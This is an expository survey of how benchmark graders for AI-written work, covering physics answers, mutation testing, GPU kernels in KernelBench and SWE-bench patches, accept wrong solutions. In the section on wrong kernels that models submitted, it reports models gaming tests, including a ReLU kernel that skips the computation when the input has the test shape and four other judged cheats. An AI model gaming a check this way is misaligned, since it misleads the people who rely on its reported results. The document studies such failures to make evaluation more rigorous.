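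TPBench requires every final answer to be a Python function. Its grader runs this function and the expert's on the same inputs and compares the results within a tolerance, so equivalent formulas pass however they are written. The inputs cover different ranges and include negative or complex values where appropriate. Chung and colleagues also tried using a language model to compare answers, but in early 2025 they found this very error-prone, because the models often could not tell whether two expressions were equivalent. Because the grader compares only final answers, a solution with two mistakes that cancel out will pass.

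Numerical tests don't work for every kind of answer. TPBench leaves out problems whose final answers contain tensors, derivatives, integrals or manifolds, because these can have many equivalent forms that are hard to recognise. In quantum mechanics, the order of two operators A and B can matter, so AB and BA may be different answers, but they become equal when a tester substitutes numbers for A and B. *CMT-Benchmark* (Pan, Berg and colleagues, 2025), a set of 50 problems in condensed matter theory, therefore uses a grader that rearranges such products into a standard order before comparing them.

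Kahlmeyer and colleagues compared symbolic and numerical checks. For each physics formula in a set from the Feynman lectures, they used SymPy to write an equivalent version and made a wrong version by replacing one variable, x₀, with x₀ + 1. In the symbolic check, they tried to show that the difference or the ratio of two formulas was constant. In the numerical check, they tested the same thing at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100.

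| Check | Pairs judged correctly | Average time | Mistake it can make in principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic | 100% | 2.55 seconds | false rejection |
| Numerical | 100% | 0.03 seconds | false pass |

ERBench uses only the numerical check because it was 85 times faster and no less accurate. The last column follows the paper, but the cosh example shows that rounding can also make a numerical check reject correct formulas.

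The perfect score is weak evidence that random points catch subtle mistakes. Replacing x₀ with x₀ + 1 usually changes a formula's value almost everywhere, so nearly any random point would expose the error. The experiment did not include formulas that are wrong only in a narrow region, which are the most likely to match at all 1,000 random points.

ERBench also deliberately accepts a formula that differs from the true one by a constant factor or a constant offset. This makes sense for recovering the general form of a law from data. An evaluator checking a derivation would have to remove that rule, because it would accept 2ab/(a + b), twice the correct value, as the reduced mass.

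## Scoring test inputs by the wrong versions they reject

Mutation analysis measures the quality of tests before any AI-generated work has to pass them. An evaluator makes many wrong versions of a correct solution and counts how many the tests reject. Kahlmeyer and colleagues did a small version of this when they changed x₀ to x₀ + 1 in correct formulas to see whether their checks would detect the change.

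The evaluator first confirms that the reference solution passes every test, then makes the mutants, with one small change in each. Software tools can do this automatically with rules called mutation operators, such as replacing + with −, replacing < with ≤, or deleting a statement. The evaluator then runs the tests on each mutant. A test kills a mutant if the mutant fails it, and a mutant that passes every test survives. Some survivors are equivalent mutants, which no test could kill, and the evaluator leaves these out of the count. The rest are mistakes that the tests miss, and each one calls for a new input. If M mutants run, E of them are equivalent and the tests kill K, then

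mutation score = K / (M − E).

### A kill matrix for the sample variance

The sample variance of n numbers with mean x̄ is Σ(x − x̄)²/(n − 1). Suppose an evaluator writes three mutants. The first divides by n instead of n − 1, the second measures deviations from the median instead of the mean, and the third sums absolute deviations instead of squared ones. A kill matrix lists which mutants each test kills.

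| Test input | Correct variance | Divides by n | Centres on the median | Absolute deviations | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [2, 2, 2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 3 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 1 | 0.67 (killed) | 1 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| [1, 2] | 0.5 | 0.25 (killed) | 0.5 | 1 (killed) | 2 of 3 |
| [1, 2, 6] | 7 | 4.67 (killed) | 8.5 (killed) | 3 (killed) | 3 of 3 |

The list [1, 2, 3] is a natural first choice but a poor one. Its mean equals its median, as in any symmetric list, so the second mutant survives. Its deviations are −1, 0 and 1, whose squares equal their absolute values, so the third survives too. The list [1, 2, 6] is a separating input for all three mutants, so an evaluator with time for only one test should choose it.

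Code coverage can't distinguish these four tests. A variance function without branches runs every line on any list, so coverage is 100% in every row of the table, even where the test rejects none of the wrong versions.

The tolerance also affects the score. Dividing by n makes the result too small by a fraction 1/n, so an oracle with a 1% tolerance accepts this mutant on any list of more than 100 numbers. A data set with thousands of rows would therefore not expose this mistake, even though it may look like a more demanding test than [1, 2, 6].

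### Equivalent mutants

*Lecture 2*, notes from a software engineering course, gives a simple example of an equivalent mutant. A function returns the smaller of two numbers, a and b, by checking whether a < b. Changing the check to a ≤ b doesn't affect the result, because if the numbers are equal, either one is the right answer. No general procedure can identify every such mutant. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (Kiele, Saad and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent.

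Equivalence can also depend on the arithmetic. Many textbooks give a shortcut formula for the variance, (Σx² − nx̄²)/(n − 1). In exact arithmetic it always gives the right answer, such as (41 − 27)/2 = 7 for [1, 2, 6]. But for [100000001, 100000002, 100000003], whose variance is 1, it returns 0 in standard double-precision arithmetic. The sum of squares should exceed nx̄² by 2, but both are about 3 × 10¹⁶, and rounding removes the difference.

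Whether this mutant counts as equivalent depends on the task. If the data will never look like that list, a correct AI-generated solution may well use the shortcut, and a test that rejects it is too strict. But if the data may contain large numbers that are close together, the shortcut is a fault, and [1, 2, 6] won't expose it.

Evaluators can inflate a score by labelling survivors as equivalent too readily. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026), a study of tests for hardware designs, describes an early version of the project's mutation tool that left out 72 mutants because Bhadra had judged them equivalent by reasoning about the code. When Bhadra ran the tests on these mutants, 36 of them failed, so those 36 were not equivalent. The other 36 survived, but that doesn't prove they are equivalent.

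### The two assumptions

Nobody can write a mutant for every possible mistake. In *Hints on Test Data Selection*, DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward (1978) argued that simple mistakes are often enough because of what they called the coupling effect, in which tests that uncover simple errors tend to uncover much more complex ones. A second assumption, the competent programmer hypothesis, is that people who get a program wrong usually get it nearly right. *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation*, by Budd, DeMillo and colleagues, describes a competent programmer as someone who understands the task well and whose faulty program is "close" to a correct one.

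The coupling effect is a tendency, and the variance example contains an exception. The list [1, 1, 4] has a variance of 3 and kills all three mutants, which return 2, 4.5 and 2. But a program that makes two of the mistakes at once, centring on the median and dividing by n, also returns 3. Centring on the median raises the sum of squares from 6 to 9, and dividing by 3 instead of 2 cancels the increase. The same cancellation occurs for any three numbers of which exactly two are equal. The list [1, 2, 6] exposes the double mistake, which gives 5.67 instead of 7.

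The competent programmer hypothesis is harder to defend for AI-written work. Language models learn from human code, so they probably make many of the same slips, such as a wrong divisor or an off-by-one boundary. But a model can also write a fluent solution to a slightly different problem or choose the wrong method from the start, and no small edit of the reference solution would produce those errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard operators may overrepresent simple arithmetic and logic bugs and underrepresent the algorithmic defects common in numerical code.

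An evaluator can partly make up for this by writing mutants that use the wrong method. A tool that swaps operators and constants would change the n − 1 in the variance formula but would be unlikely to replace the mean with the median. Wrong answers that AI systems have already given to the same task are also good mutants because they are known to be realistic.

### Whether mutants resemble real faults

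In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) examined 357 real bugs from five Java projects, the collection that became Defects4J. For each bug, they compared the project's tests with and without a test that exposes it. If mutants resemble real faults, adding that test should also kill more mutants, and it did for 73% of the bugs.

Statement coverage was a weaker guide. Adding the test raised the mutation score in 75% of comparisons but raised statement coverage in only 46%. Where coverage stayed the same, the extra test still killed more mutants 59% of the time, though usually only one to three more. Such a small change is easy to miss in the overall mutation score, so the list of surviving mutants is worth reading too.

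For the other 95 bugs, the test that exposed the bug killed no additional mutants. Just and colleagues judged that better operators could cover 32 of them, such as one that swaps two arguments of a function. They saw no suitable operator for the remaining 63, and in 37 of those the developers had to change or rewrite the algorithm. The competent programmer hypothesis leaves out mistakes of this kind, but human programmers make them too. Another of the 63 was in a program that checked whether u or v was zero by testing whether u × v was zero. This check can fail with 32-bit integers, because 65,536 × 65,536 wraps round to 0.

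Just and colleagues also generated 35,141 test suites automatically. For 182 of 194 bugs, the suites that found the bug had significantly higher mutation scores than those that missed it, even when the researchers counted only mutants in code that both suites ran.

Papadakis and colleagues, in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018), argued that test suite size explains much of this relationship, because larger suites tend to kill more mutants and find more real faults. Among suites of the same size, they found only weak correlations between mutation score and real fault detection. But the suites with the highest mutation scores still found significantly more real faults than randomly chosen suites of equal size.

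Other studies also disagree. Just and colleagues describe two earlier studies that used the same 5,905-line C program. One found no practically significant difference between the share of mutants and the share of real faults that tests detected. The other used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation between the two shares. *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) mentions a study that concluded mutants may be poor substitutes for real faults when researchers compare ways of ordering tests.

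The evidence is therefore stronger for using mutants to improve a set of tests than for using the score to predict how many real faults the tests will catch. Most of it also comes from ordinary software. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025) found no earlier systematic work on whether mutants of deep learning systems represent the real faults in those systems.

### Mutants written by language models

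Since then, researchers have used language models to write mutants that are harder to kill or closer to real bugs. Kiele and colleagues gave five models a programming problem, its correct solution and its tests, and asked for a subtle bug that would pass those tests. The problems came from HumanEval, which has 7.7 tests per problem on average, and MBPP, which has three. The researchers ran each mutant that passed the original tests on EvalPlus, which extends HumanEval with 80 times as many tests and MBPP with 35 times as many. They counted a mutant as a verified fault if it failed at least one of the new tests.

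| How the mutant was made | Verified faults, HumanEval | Verified faults, MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, shown the tests | 87.8% | 79.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, not shown the tests | 12.2% | 23.0% |
| mutmut, a tool with fixed rules | 4.4% | 5.7% |

The model had one attempt per problem. With up to two retries and feedback on what had gone wrong, it found a verified fault for 98% of the HumanEval problems. The weakest model, GPT 4.1 Mini, succeeded on 32% of them in one attempt. The median fault caused roughly 10–30% of the extended tests to fail, depending on the model and prompt, so a few more tests would often have exposed it.

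Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote 65 mutants that passed both the original tests and EvalPlus. One of the researchers read them and classified 49 as real bugs, nine as equivalent and seven as ambiguous because the problem didn't define the right behaviour. One HumanEval problem, for example, is to count how often a substring occurs in a string, but no test uses an empty substring. These results show how easily a model can find a false pass when it looks for one, but not how often a model trying to solve the problem produces one by accident.

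Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, instead tried to make mutants resemble real bugs. Their system SMART splits the code into small pieces and finds similar examples among 130,000 past bugs and their fixes. It generates mutants with a model they fine-tuned on 13,760 mutants known to fail the same tests as real bugs. They tested it on 1,991 Java bugs. Of the tests that expose those bugs, 93% also killed at least one SMART mutant, compared with 58% for LLMut, an earlier method.

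Part of that gap exists because SMART usually produced more mutants and so had more chances of a match. But with the largest open model, both methods produced about 23,000 mutants for the Defects4J bugs, and SMART still led 93% to 78%.

Wang and colleagues also measured how closely each mutant matched its bug. If A is the set of tests that fail on the mutant and B the set that fail on the bug, the Ochiai coefficient is |A ∩ B|/√(|A||B|). It equals 1 when the same tests fail on both. If the bug fails one test and the mutant fails that test and three others, the coefficient is 0.5. SMART averaged 0.38, compared with 0.26 for LLMut, so even SMART's mutants typically behave quite differently from the bugs they are meant to imitate.

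### Meta's deployed system

*Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH that uses mutants to write new tests. A language model reads a description of a past privacy bug and inserts similar bugs into other code to create mutants. The system keeps the mutants that pass all existing tests, and for each one the model tries to write a test that the original code passes and the mutant fails.

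Foster and colleagues applied ACH to 10,795 classes (units of code) from Android apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram. It produced 9,095 mutants that compiled and passed the existing tests. A quarter of these were identical to the original code, and a second language model screened the rest for equivalence. ACH treated 4,660 mutants as real changes and produced 571 new tests from them. Of these, 277 ran no lines that the existing tests had missed, so a team that judged tests only by line coverage would have discarded them. Engineers reviewed 191 of the new tests and accepted 73%, but they judged only 36% of the tests they rated for privacy relevance to be relevant.

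The researchers checked the equivalence screening by hand on 381 mutants. On its own, the language model found only 47% of the equivalent ones. In 93 of the 381, the only change was an added comment, sometimes describing a bug that wasn't there, which could mislead the model. After the researchers automatically stripped out added comments and identical code, the combined screening found 96% of the equivalent mutants. They counted a mutant as different if it changed any local value, even if the change would never reach an output, so an evaluator who judges only final outputs would probably find more equivalent mutants.

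Mistakes in this screening matter less for ACH than for a mutation score. As *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) explains, ACH keeps a test only if it kills a mutant, so an equivalent mutant wastes computing time but never leads to a test. In a mutation score, each equivalent mutant left in makes the tests look worse than they are.

### An audit of hardware benchmarks

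Bhadra used mutation analysis to audit RTLLM v2.0, a benchmark in which AI systems write code that describes digital circuits. Each of its 50 designs comes with a reference solution and a testbench, a program that feeds inputs to the circuit and checks its outputs. Bhadra made small changes to the reference solutions, such as flipping a comparison, deleting an assignment or inverting an output, and ran the testbenches on the altered versions.

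Bhadra excluded four designs because their reference circuits did not pass in the simulator used. One of those circuits gave a wrong answer for 123 divided by 123. For the other 46 designs, the testbenches killed 440 of 775 mutants, or 57%. The median score per design was 74%, and 33 designs fell below Bhadra's 95% minimum. The testbenches killed every mutant for 13 designs and none for three.

Some of these scores are unreliable because they are based on very few mutants. An 8-bit adder scored 0% on a single mutant, though that mutant inverted the sum, which any useful test of an adder should catch. Small samples don't explain the low scores overall, because the designs with the most mutants did worse than the rest, with a median of 61%. Some of the 320 mutants that survived may behave identically to the original designs, in which case the true scores are higher.

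This kind of audit needs a correct solution to alter. Bhadra could not repeat it on CVDP, a hardware benchmark from NVIDIA, because the company withholds the reference solutions to keep them out of training data.

### What a high score can't show

A score of 100% covers only the mistakes someone thought to include. Suppose a program removes repeated values before it computes the variance. It passes on [1, 2, 6], which killed all three mutants, because that list has no repeats. On [2, 2, 2], which killed none, it is left with one value and divides by zero. An evaluator who had deleted that test because of its score would have lost the only one of the four that exposes this mistake.

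A score of 95% would mean that a wrong AI-generated answer has a 5% chance of passing only if AI systems made the same mistakes as the mutants, in the same proportions. Wang and colleagues warn that a high score may simply mean that the mutants are easy to kill. For example, the list [1, 2, 3] kills one of the three variance mutants, which gives it a score of 33%. If the evaluator adds seven more mutants that always return some wrong constant, such as 50, the list's score rises to 80%, even though it still misses the same two mistakes.

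The score doesn't count false rejections either, so a check that rejects everything except the reference solution gets 100%. An outside review found this kind of fault in Bhadra's audit tool. When the hidden test files were missing, every mutant failed for that reason alone, and the tool reported a perfect score. To guard against this, an evaluator can run several correct solutions written in different ways, including one that uses the shortcut formula, to confirm that they all pass.

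The score also can't reveal a mistake in the reference solution. If the evaluator's reference for the sample variance divides by n, the expected output for the test input [1, 2, 6] will be 4.67, and a program that correctly returns 7 will count as another killed mutant.

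## Generated GPU kernels: narrow inputs and loose tolerances

A GPU kernel is a small program that thousands of threads run at once on a graphics processor. Kernels determine much of the speed of modern AI systems, so researchers and companies now ask language models to write faster ones. Checking a kernel is harder than checking the circuits in Bhadra's audit, because two correct kernels may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different results from rounding. The oracle therefore needs a tolerance, but a tolerance wide enough to allow for rounding differences can also accept wrong results. Developers use the same checks as rewards when they train models to write kernels, so a model can learn to write kernels that pass the check even if they are wrong.

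### How KernelBench checks a kernel

*KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks for language models: 100 single operations (such as a matrix multiplication), 100 short chains of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Each task includes a reference solution in PyTorch, a Python library for neural networks, and the code that generates the test inputs. The model has to write a faster replacement. The grader runs both programs on five random inputs of a fixed size and compares the results.

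An output passes if every element y is close enough to the reference value r:

|y − r| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 |r|.

*Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule in an audit of the benchmark. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the default tolerance as 0.0001 instead, so the setting may have changed between versions.

Ouyang and colleagues settled on five randomly drawn inputs per kernel after an experiment with 100 generated kernels. Thirty-one did not compile, crashed or returned an output of the wrong shape. Another 50 gave the right values on every input, whether tested on five or 100, and the remaining 19 were wrong on every input in both tests. Using 100 inputs instead of five changed no verdicts, so five looked like a good compromise between catching errors and saving time.

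That is a sound reason not to draw 100 inputs from the same distribution, but it doesn't show that the 50 accepted kernels were correct. If the distribution contains no negative numbers, a kernel that fails only on negative numbers passes every test, whether there are five or 100. Du and colleagues make this point about KernelBench, whose official inputs they describe as random numbers between 0 and 1. However, the example task in Ouyang and colleagues' paper draws its inputs from a normal distribution, so about half of them are negative.

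### Two mistakes that always pass

A softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, by computing e^x for each number and dividing by the total. One KernelBench task applies it to 393,216 elements, so the average share is about 2.5 millionths. The tolerance of 0.01 is about 4,000 times the average share, and Du and colleagues found that a kernel that returns only zeros passes every official test.

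Shorter lists can hide the zeros too. With inputs between 0 and 1, the largest share among d elements is about 1.58/d, which falls below the tolerance once d exceeds roughly 160. Changing one element of the long list to 20 and keeping the rest between 0 and 1 exposes the zeros, because that element's share is then about 0.999 and an output of 0 is far outside the tolerance. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses inputs of this kind in its benchmark, multiplying about one element in a thousand by 50.

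The logarithm of the same softmax is easier to check because a share of 2.5 millionths becomes about −12.9. Du and colleagues planted faults in both programs, which have the same structure, and the tolerance hid 28 faults in softmax but only nine in log-softmax.

The other mistake is testing on too narrow a range of inputs, which can hide errors however strict the tolerance. ReLU, an operation in many neural networks, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. If all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a kernel that omits the ReLU returns exactly the right output. Softmax programs usually subtract the largest input from every element first, because e^x overflows in single precision when x exceeds about 88. With inputs below 1, nothing overflows, so a kernel that skips this step can still pass.

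### How many planted faults pass the check

Du and colleagues used mutation analysis to measure how much the official check misses. They had a language model write kernels for 188 problems and confirmed each one against the reference. They then applied 124 fixed rules to these kernels to produce 10,303 mutants. They discarded 2,050 that did not compile, duplicated another mutant or matched the original, which left 8,253.

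They counted a mutant only if they had found a separating input on which the correct kernel passed. This left 7,384 mutants, of which the official check missed 1,248 (16.9%). If the other 869 are also all real faults, the rate rises to 25.7%.

| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Divides instead of multiplying | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swaps two axes | 749 | 14.4% |
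| Semantic | Returns the last of several equal maxima, not the first | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skips the last row of a sum | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Removes a point where threads wait for one another | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Stores results in half precision | 271 | 78.6% |

All three causes of a false pass occur here. Many boundary faults are in code that handles the elements left over when the data don't divide evenly into blocks. The official sizes do divide evenly, so that code never runs. A kernel that returns the wrong one of two equal maxima runs its faulty line every time, but random inputs almost never contain such a tie. If a kernel averaging 121 similar values leaves one out of the sum, the result changes by about 0.8%, which is within the tolerance.

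The overall miss rate depends on the mix of mutants. Almost half are arithmetic faults, which the check catches well. If each kind of fault had equal weight, the miss rate would be 28%. The precision figure also comes mostly from one rule, which stores results in half precision and produced 183 of the 271 precision mutants. The check missed 169 of those, but only about half of the other precision faults. Half precision usually changes a value by less than 0.05%, so these mutants probably fail only on unusual inputs, such as ones that produce numbers above the format's limit of 65,504.

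The 16.9% is the share of planted faults that the tests missed, not the share of accepted kernels that are wrong. Ouyang and colleagues' experiment, in which 19 kernels returned wrong values and 50 passed, allows a rough estimate of the second share. If the tests caught 83.1% of the kernels with wrong values, as they did with planted faults, about four more were among the 50 that passed, or 8%. This estimate assumes that models make the same kinds of mistake that the mutation rules introduce, and the evidence for that is thin. Du and colleagues asked a model for 60 optimised kernels and found three wrong ones. One didn't compile, and the other two had the kinds of fault that the rules cover.

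### Harsh inputs can reject correct kernels

Testing with larger numbers helps only up to a point. Single precision keeps about seven digits, so (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Both are legitimate ways to add the same three numbers, but their results differ by more than an oracle's tolerance of 0.01.

Du and colleagues found that, for a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, scaling up the inputs by a factor of 300 was enough to make a correct kernel fail. The large terms nearly cancel, which leaves a small result with a narrow tolerance, but their rounding errors remain. If all the inputs have the same sign, nothing cancels and the tolerance grows with the result, so a correct kernel can still pass with much larger inputs.

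At least one proposed test method seems to go past this limit. According to Du and colleagues, *The Correctness Illusion* (Sarkar, 2026) uses nine hand-planted bugs to show that the usual checks are weak, and proposes testing with a wide range of random inputs. Sarkar released no code, so Du and colleagues rebuilt the method from the paper, with inputs spanning six powers of ten. Their version caught 86.2% of planted faults but rejected correct kernels 107 times. Some of those rejections may come from the reconstruction. Du and colleagues report that in an early version of their audit, they guessed the input scale of KernelBench-Verified wrongly and saw false rejections that the real benchmark doesn't cause.

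### Two chosen inputs instead of five random ones

Du and colleagues had recorded which inputs killed which mutants, so they could pick a small set of inputs for each problem. Their program takes the input that kills the most mutants, then the one that kills the most of those left, and continues until none remain. This is a standard approximate solution to the set cover problem.

| Inputs per problem | Detected, all mutants | Detected, held-out mutants |
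|---|---|---|
| 5 random (official check) | 83.1% | 82.9% |
| 1 chosen | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| 2 chosen | 98.0% | 94.8% |
| 3 chosen | 99.5% | 96.4% |
| 5 chosen | 100% | 96.6% |

The 100% isn't surprising, because a mutant counts only if some known input kills it. The last column is a fairer test, since the researchers chose the inputs using half of each problem's mutants and tested those inputs on the other half. But the same 124 rules produced both halves, so this is weak evidence about new kinds of mistakes.

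For 86 of the 152 problems in this analysis, one ordinary random input and one input aimed at a particular kind of fault were enough. The random input still matters because 90 mutants failed only on dense random data. When an input is mostly zeros, a kernel that reads the wrong position usually reads another zero.

Du and colleagues tested what a language model needs to know to design the targeted inputs. They took 1,154 mutants, from 30 problems, that had passed on all the official inputs.

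| What the generator knew | Mutants killed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random inputs over a wide range) | 21.6% |
| That tests may miss subtle bugs | 42.9% |
| The kinds of fault and the safe input sizes | 61.0% |
| The edited lines of ten actual mutants | 57.3% |

The researchers conclude that a general description of the faults helps more than examples, because a model that sees particular mutants designs its inputs around them. The difference between their results is too small to be sure of that. The model also wrote more sets of inputs per problem when it had the general description, which gave it more chances to catch a fault. There is stronger evidence that either one helps more than a vague warning.

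### Faults inside whole networks

Du and colleagues also planted faults in 48 of KernelBench's complete networks, where the many later layers can mask an early error. The official check missed 17.3% of the 8,519 mutants with a known separating input, nearly the same share as for the smaller problems. But the researchers searched less thoroughly for separating inputs in these networks. Of all 12,361 distinct mutants, 43.0% passed, compared with 25.7% for the smaller problems, though some of those that passed may be equivalent mutants.

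The pass rate varied widely between networks. About 90% of the mutants passed in VGG-19 and SqueezeNet, two image classifiers that Du and colleagues describe as long chains of similar layers. Only 11% passed in ResNet-18, which has 51 kernels, and 14% in SwinMLP, which has 71. Those two networks regularly normalise their values, or rescale them to a standard size. The position of the fault mattered less. 44–49% of mutants passed when the fault was in the first half of a network, and 39% when it was in the last quarter.

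Depth alone therefore doesn't hide faults. The masking probably occurs because values shrink from layer to layer in an untrained network without normalisation, until the whole output is small compared with the tolerance. Zhang and colleagues report that some of KernelBench's deep networks give outputs close to the rounding error of single precision. If this explanation is right, much of the masking has the same cause as the softmax problem, and a stricter tolerance or larger signals would reveal the faults.

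For two of the 50 networks, the official comparison can't fairly judge any kernel. Du and colleagues ran the reference solutions in single and double precision, and for these two networks the results differed by more than the benchmark's tolerance. One network produces numbers as large as 10²⁰, and in the other the two results differ by up to 0.74.

### Wrong kernels that models submitted

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin et al., 2025) re-examines kernels that an AI system wrote for KernelBench. It concludes that the benchmark overestimated the share of correct kernels by 31 percentage points because its tests vary only the inputs' values, not their shape or memory layout.

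Part of that gap probably comes from a disagreement about the task. KernelBench specifies the exact shape of the input, and Zhang and colleagues argue that tailoring a kernel to one shape is a legitimate way to make it fast. A kernel that fails on other shapes would be a bad addition to a general library but may still be a correct answer to the benchmark's task.

Some tasks accept almost any output. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran their own kernel-writing system on the 200 tasks in KernelBench's first two levels, then looked for such tasks. For example, they flagged a task if all its outputs lay between −0.01 and 0.01, or if the output varied by less than 0.01 when the random inputs changed. The second test flagged 22 tasks, including softmax. When they excluded all the flagged tasks, their kernels'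 average speedup fell from 3.13 times to 1.49 times. However, most of the flagged tasks had a different problem, a needlessly slow reference solution.

Zhang and colleagues found three tasks whose correct output is zero for every possible input. A kernel that always returns zeros is correct on these tasks, so no choice of inputs or tolerance could make it fail. They removed the tasks from their benchmark.

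They then tested kernels from seven models on each original input and on that input multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. For 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model had written a kernel that passed on the original input but failed on a multiplied version. This figure counts problems, not kernels, so a problem is included even if the other six models solved it correctly.

Some of these kernels depended on the test inputs by design. For the ReLU task, GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returns the input unchanged if it has the exact shape of the test input, and runs a proper ReLU otherwise. Skipping the computation made it 374 times as fast as the reference. Negative inputs of that shape exposed the trick, but a test with a different shape would have missed it.

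Other failures look like honest mistakes. Another kernel by GPT-5.5 computes a variance with a version of the shortcut formula from the previous section. Its error was below 0.0001 on the original inputs but reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times as large.

One wrong kernel, written by Kimi K2.6, passed on all four versions. The task was to compute the average of max(0, 1 − pt) over a table of predictions p, where every column has a label t of 1 or −1. The kernel matches the labels to the rows instead. If the predictions are random numbers between 0 and 1, both the right and the wrong average are close to 1 minus half the average label. With 32,768 rows and columns, they typically differ by about 0.00001. Multiplying all the predictions by the same number doesn't expose the error, because they remain unrelated to the labels. To expose it, a test needs predictions that depend on the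 labels. For example, if p is 1 in the columns with label 1 and 0 in the others, and the labels are evenly split, the correct average is 0.5 and the wrong one is 1.

To look for more cases, Zhang and colleagues had two language models read the code of 453 kernels that passed every test and ran faster than the reference. Both models flagged six of the kernels, and the researchers judged four of those, or 0.9% of the 453, to be real cheats. This probably understates the rate of false passes, because it leaves out eight kernels that only one model flagged. The researchers describe those eight as using incorrect algebra that happened to stay within the tolerance.

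The four cheats did not recur in new kernels generated with a prompt that left out the test inputs. Four cases are too few to show how well this works in general. Leaving out the inputs can also make the kernels slower, because a model needs to know the input shape to write the fastest kernel.

KernelBench-Verified also uses a stricter tolerance of 0.001. When Du and colleagues tested it on planted faults, it detected 8.5 percentage points more of them than the official check did. The new inputs contributed 4.0 points and the stricter tolerance 4.5. Some faults appear only with a different input shape, so adding more inputs multiplied by a constant would not reveal them.

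Zhang and colleagues say a still stricter tolerance would mostly add false rejections. At 0.0001, the share of single-operation tasks that GPT-5.5 solved fell from 99% to 83%. They estimate that rounding alone can produce errors of up to 0.0006 in a correct kernel that adds its terms in a different order.

### Replacing the tolerance with a proof

In *RESOLVE*, Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026) combine exact comparisons with proofs, so they don't have to choose a tolerance. They had GPT-5.6 Sol write kernels for KernelBench's 100 single operations and retried until each one passed the benchmark's own tests. Two of the accepted kernels, for ELU and hardtanh, were empty. Both operations leave numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, which may be why the empty kernels passed.

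The method runs each kernel on ten families of inputs, including sparse data, ties, awkward magnitudes and numbers that nearly cancel. If the kernel's outputs match the reference's bit for bit, as they did for 15 of the 100 kernels, the check ends there. Otherwise, an AI agent rewrites both programs in a simpler form with as little parallelism as possible, and each rewrite must match its original bit for bit on all the tests. Agents then translate the simpler programs into a language for verified code and try to prove that both compute the same formula over the real numbers, where the order of addition makes no difference.

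The researchers took 14 kernels through the whole process and proved 11 equivalent to the reference. Two others used operations that the proof system did not yet support. The last replaced an exponential with a polynomial approximation, which may be accurate enough in practice but is not the same function. The median time per kernel was 143 minutes. Each proof covers every input, but only for the rewritten programs. Only tests connect those programs to the original kernels, so an input unlike any in the ten families could still reveal a difference.

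Detecting synchronisation faults requires repeated runs as well as good inputs, because the same input can give different outputs depending on which thread finishes first. Vedadi Gargary and colleagues planted 143 such faults and caught 92 by running each kernel several times and comparing the results bit by bit. Repetition alone exposed 90 of those, and the other two appeared only when the researchers delayed some threads. Of the 51 faults they missed, 28 never changed the final output, 20 involved threads that their tool could not delay separately, and three were in code that never ran.

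## Generated software patches and programs

A KernelBench task fixes the shape of the input and supplies a reference program, so the grader can run the generated program and the reference on the same random inputs and compare the results. Repairs to large programs are harder to check because they can affect code far from the lines they change, and the request is often only a few sentences from a user. Coding agents are AI systems that read a project's files, edit them and run commands until they have a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. Researchers usually judge the patch by running tests.

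Researchers first measured how many wrong programs pass benchmark tests on small, self-contained problems. EvalPlus, the 2023 extension of HumanEval and MBPP, created new test inputs by making small changes to existing ones, such as removing or repeating a list item. Pass rates fell by 15–20%, according to *Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026). This method doesn't carry over directly to large projects. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a fix there may involve several files and many dependencies, so a test generator first has to work out where a new test belongs.

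### How SWE-bench accepts a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its 2,294 tasks from resolved issues (bug reports and requests) in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. Most studies use SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that OpenAI released in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks.

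A patch must pass two sets of tests, as OpenAI explains. The fail-to-pass tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed. The pass-to-pass tests already passed before the fix, so a failure means that the patch broke something. SWE-bench takes both sets from the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the issue. It doesn't run the project's other test files, a gap that Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) describe in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*

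Developers write such tests to confirm that their fix works and to notice if someone later breaks it. They have little reason to test for mistakes that aren't in their own fix, but an agent that solves the problem another way can make those mistakes. The 2024 review did little about this because the reviewers were looking for unclear descriptions and tests that were too specific. Their filter may have favoured tasks with lenient tests, because such tests rarely reject correct work.

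### A password that was always text

One task comes from Django, a framework for building websites. The task is to make Django pass the password in the PGPASSWORD environment variable when it starts the PostgreSQL database's command-line client. Python accepts only text as the value of an environment variable, so the developers' fix converts the password to text first. Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, found 25 patches that leave out this conversion and still pass the tests.

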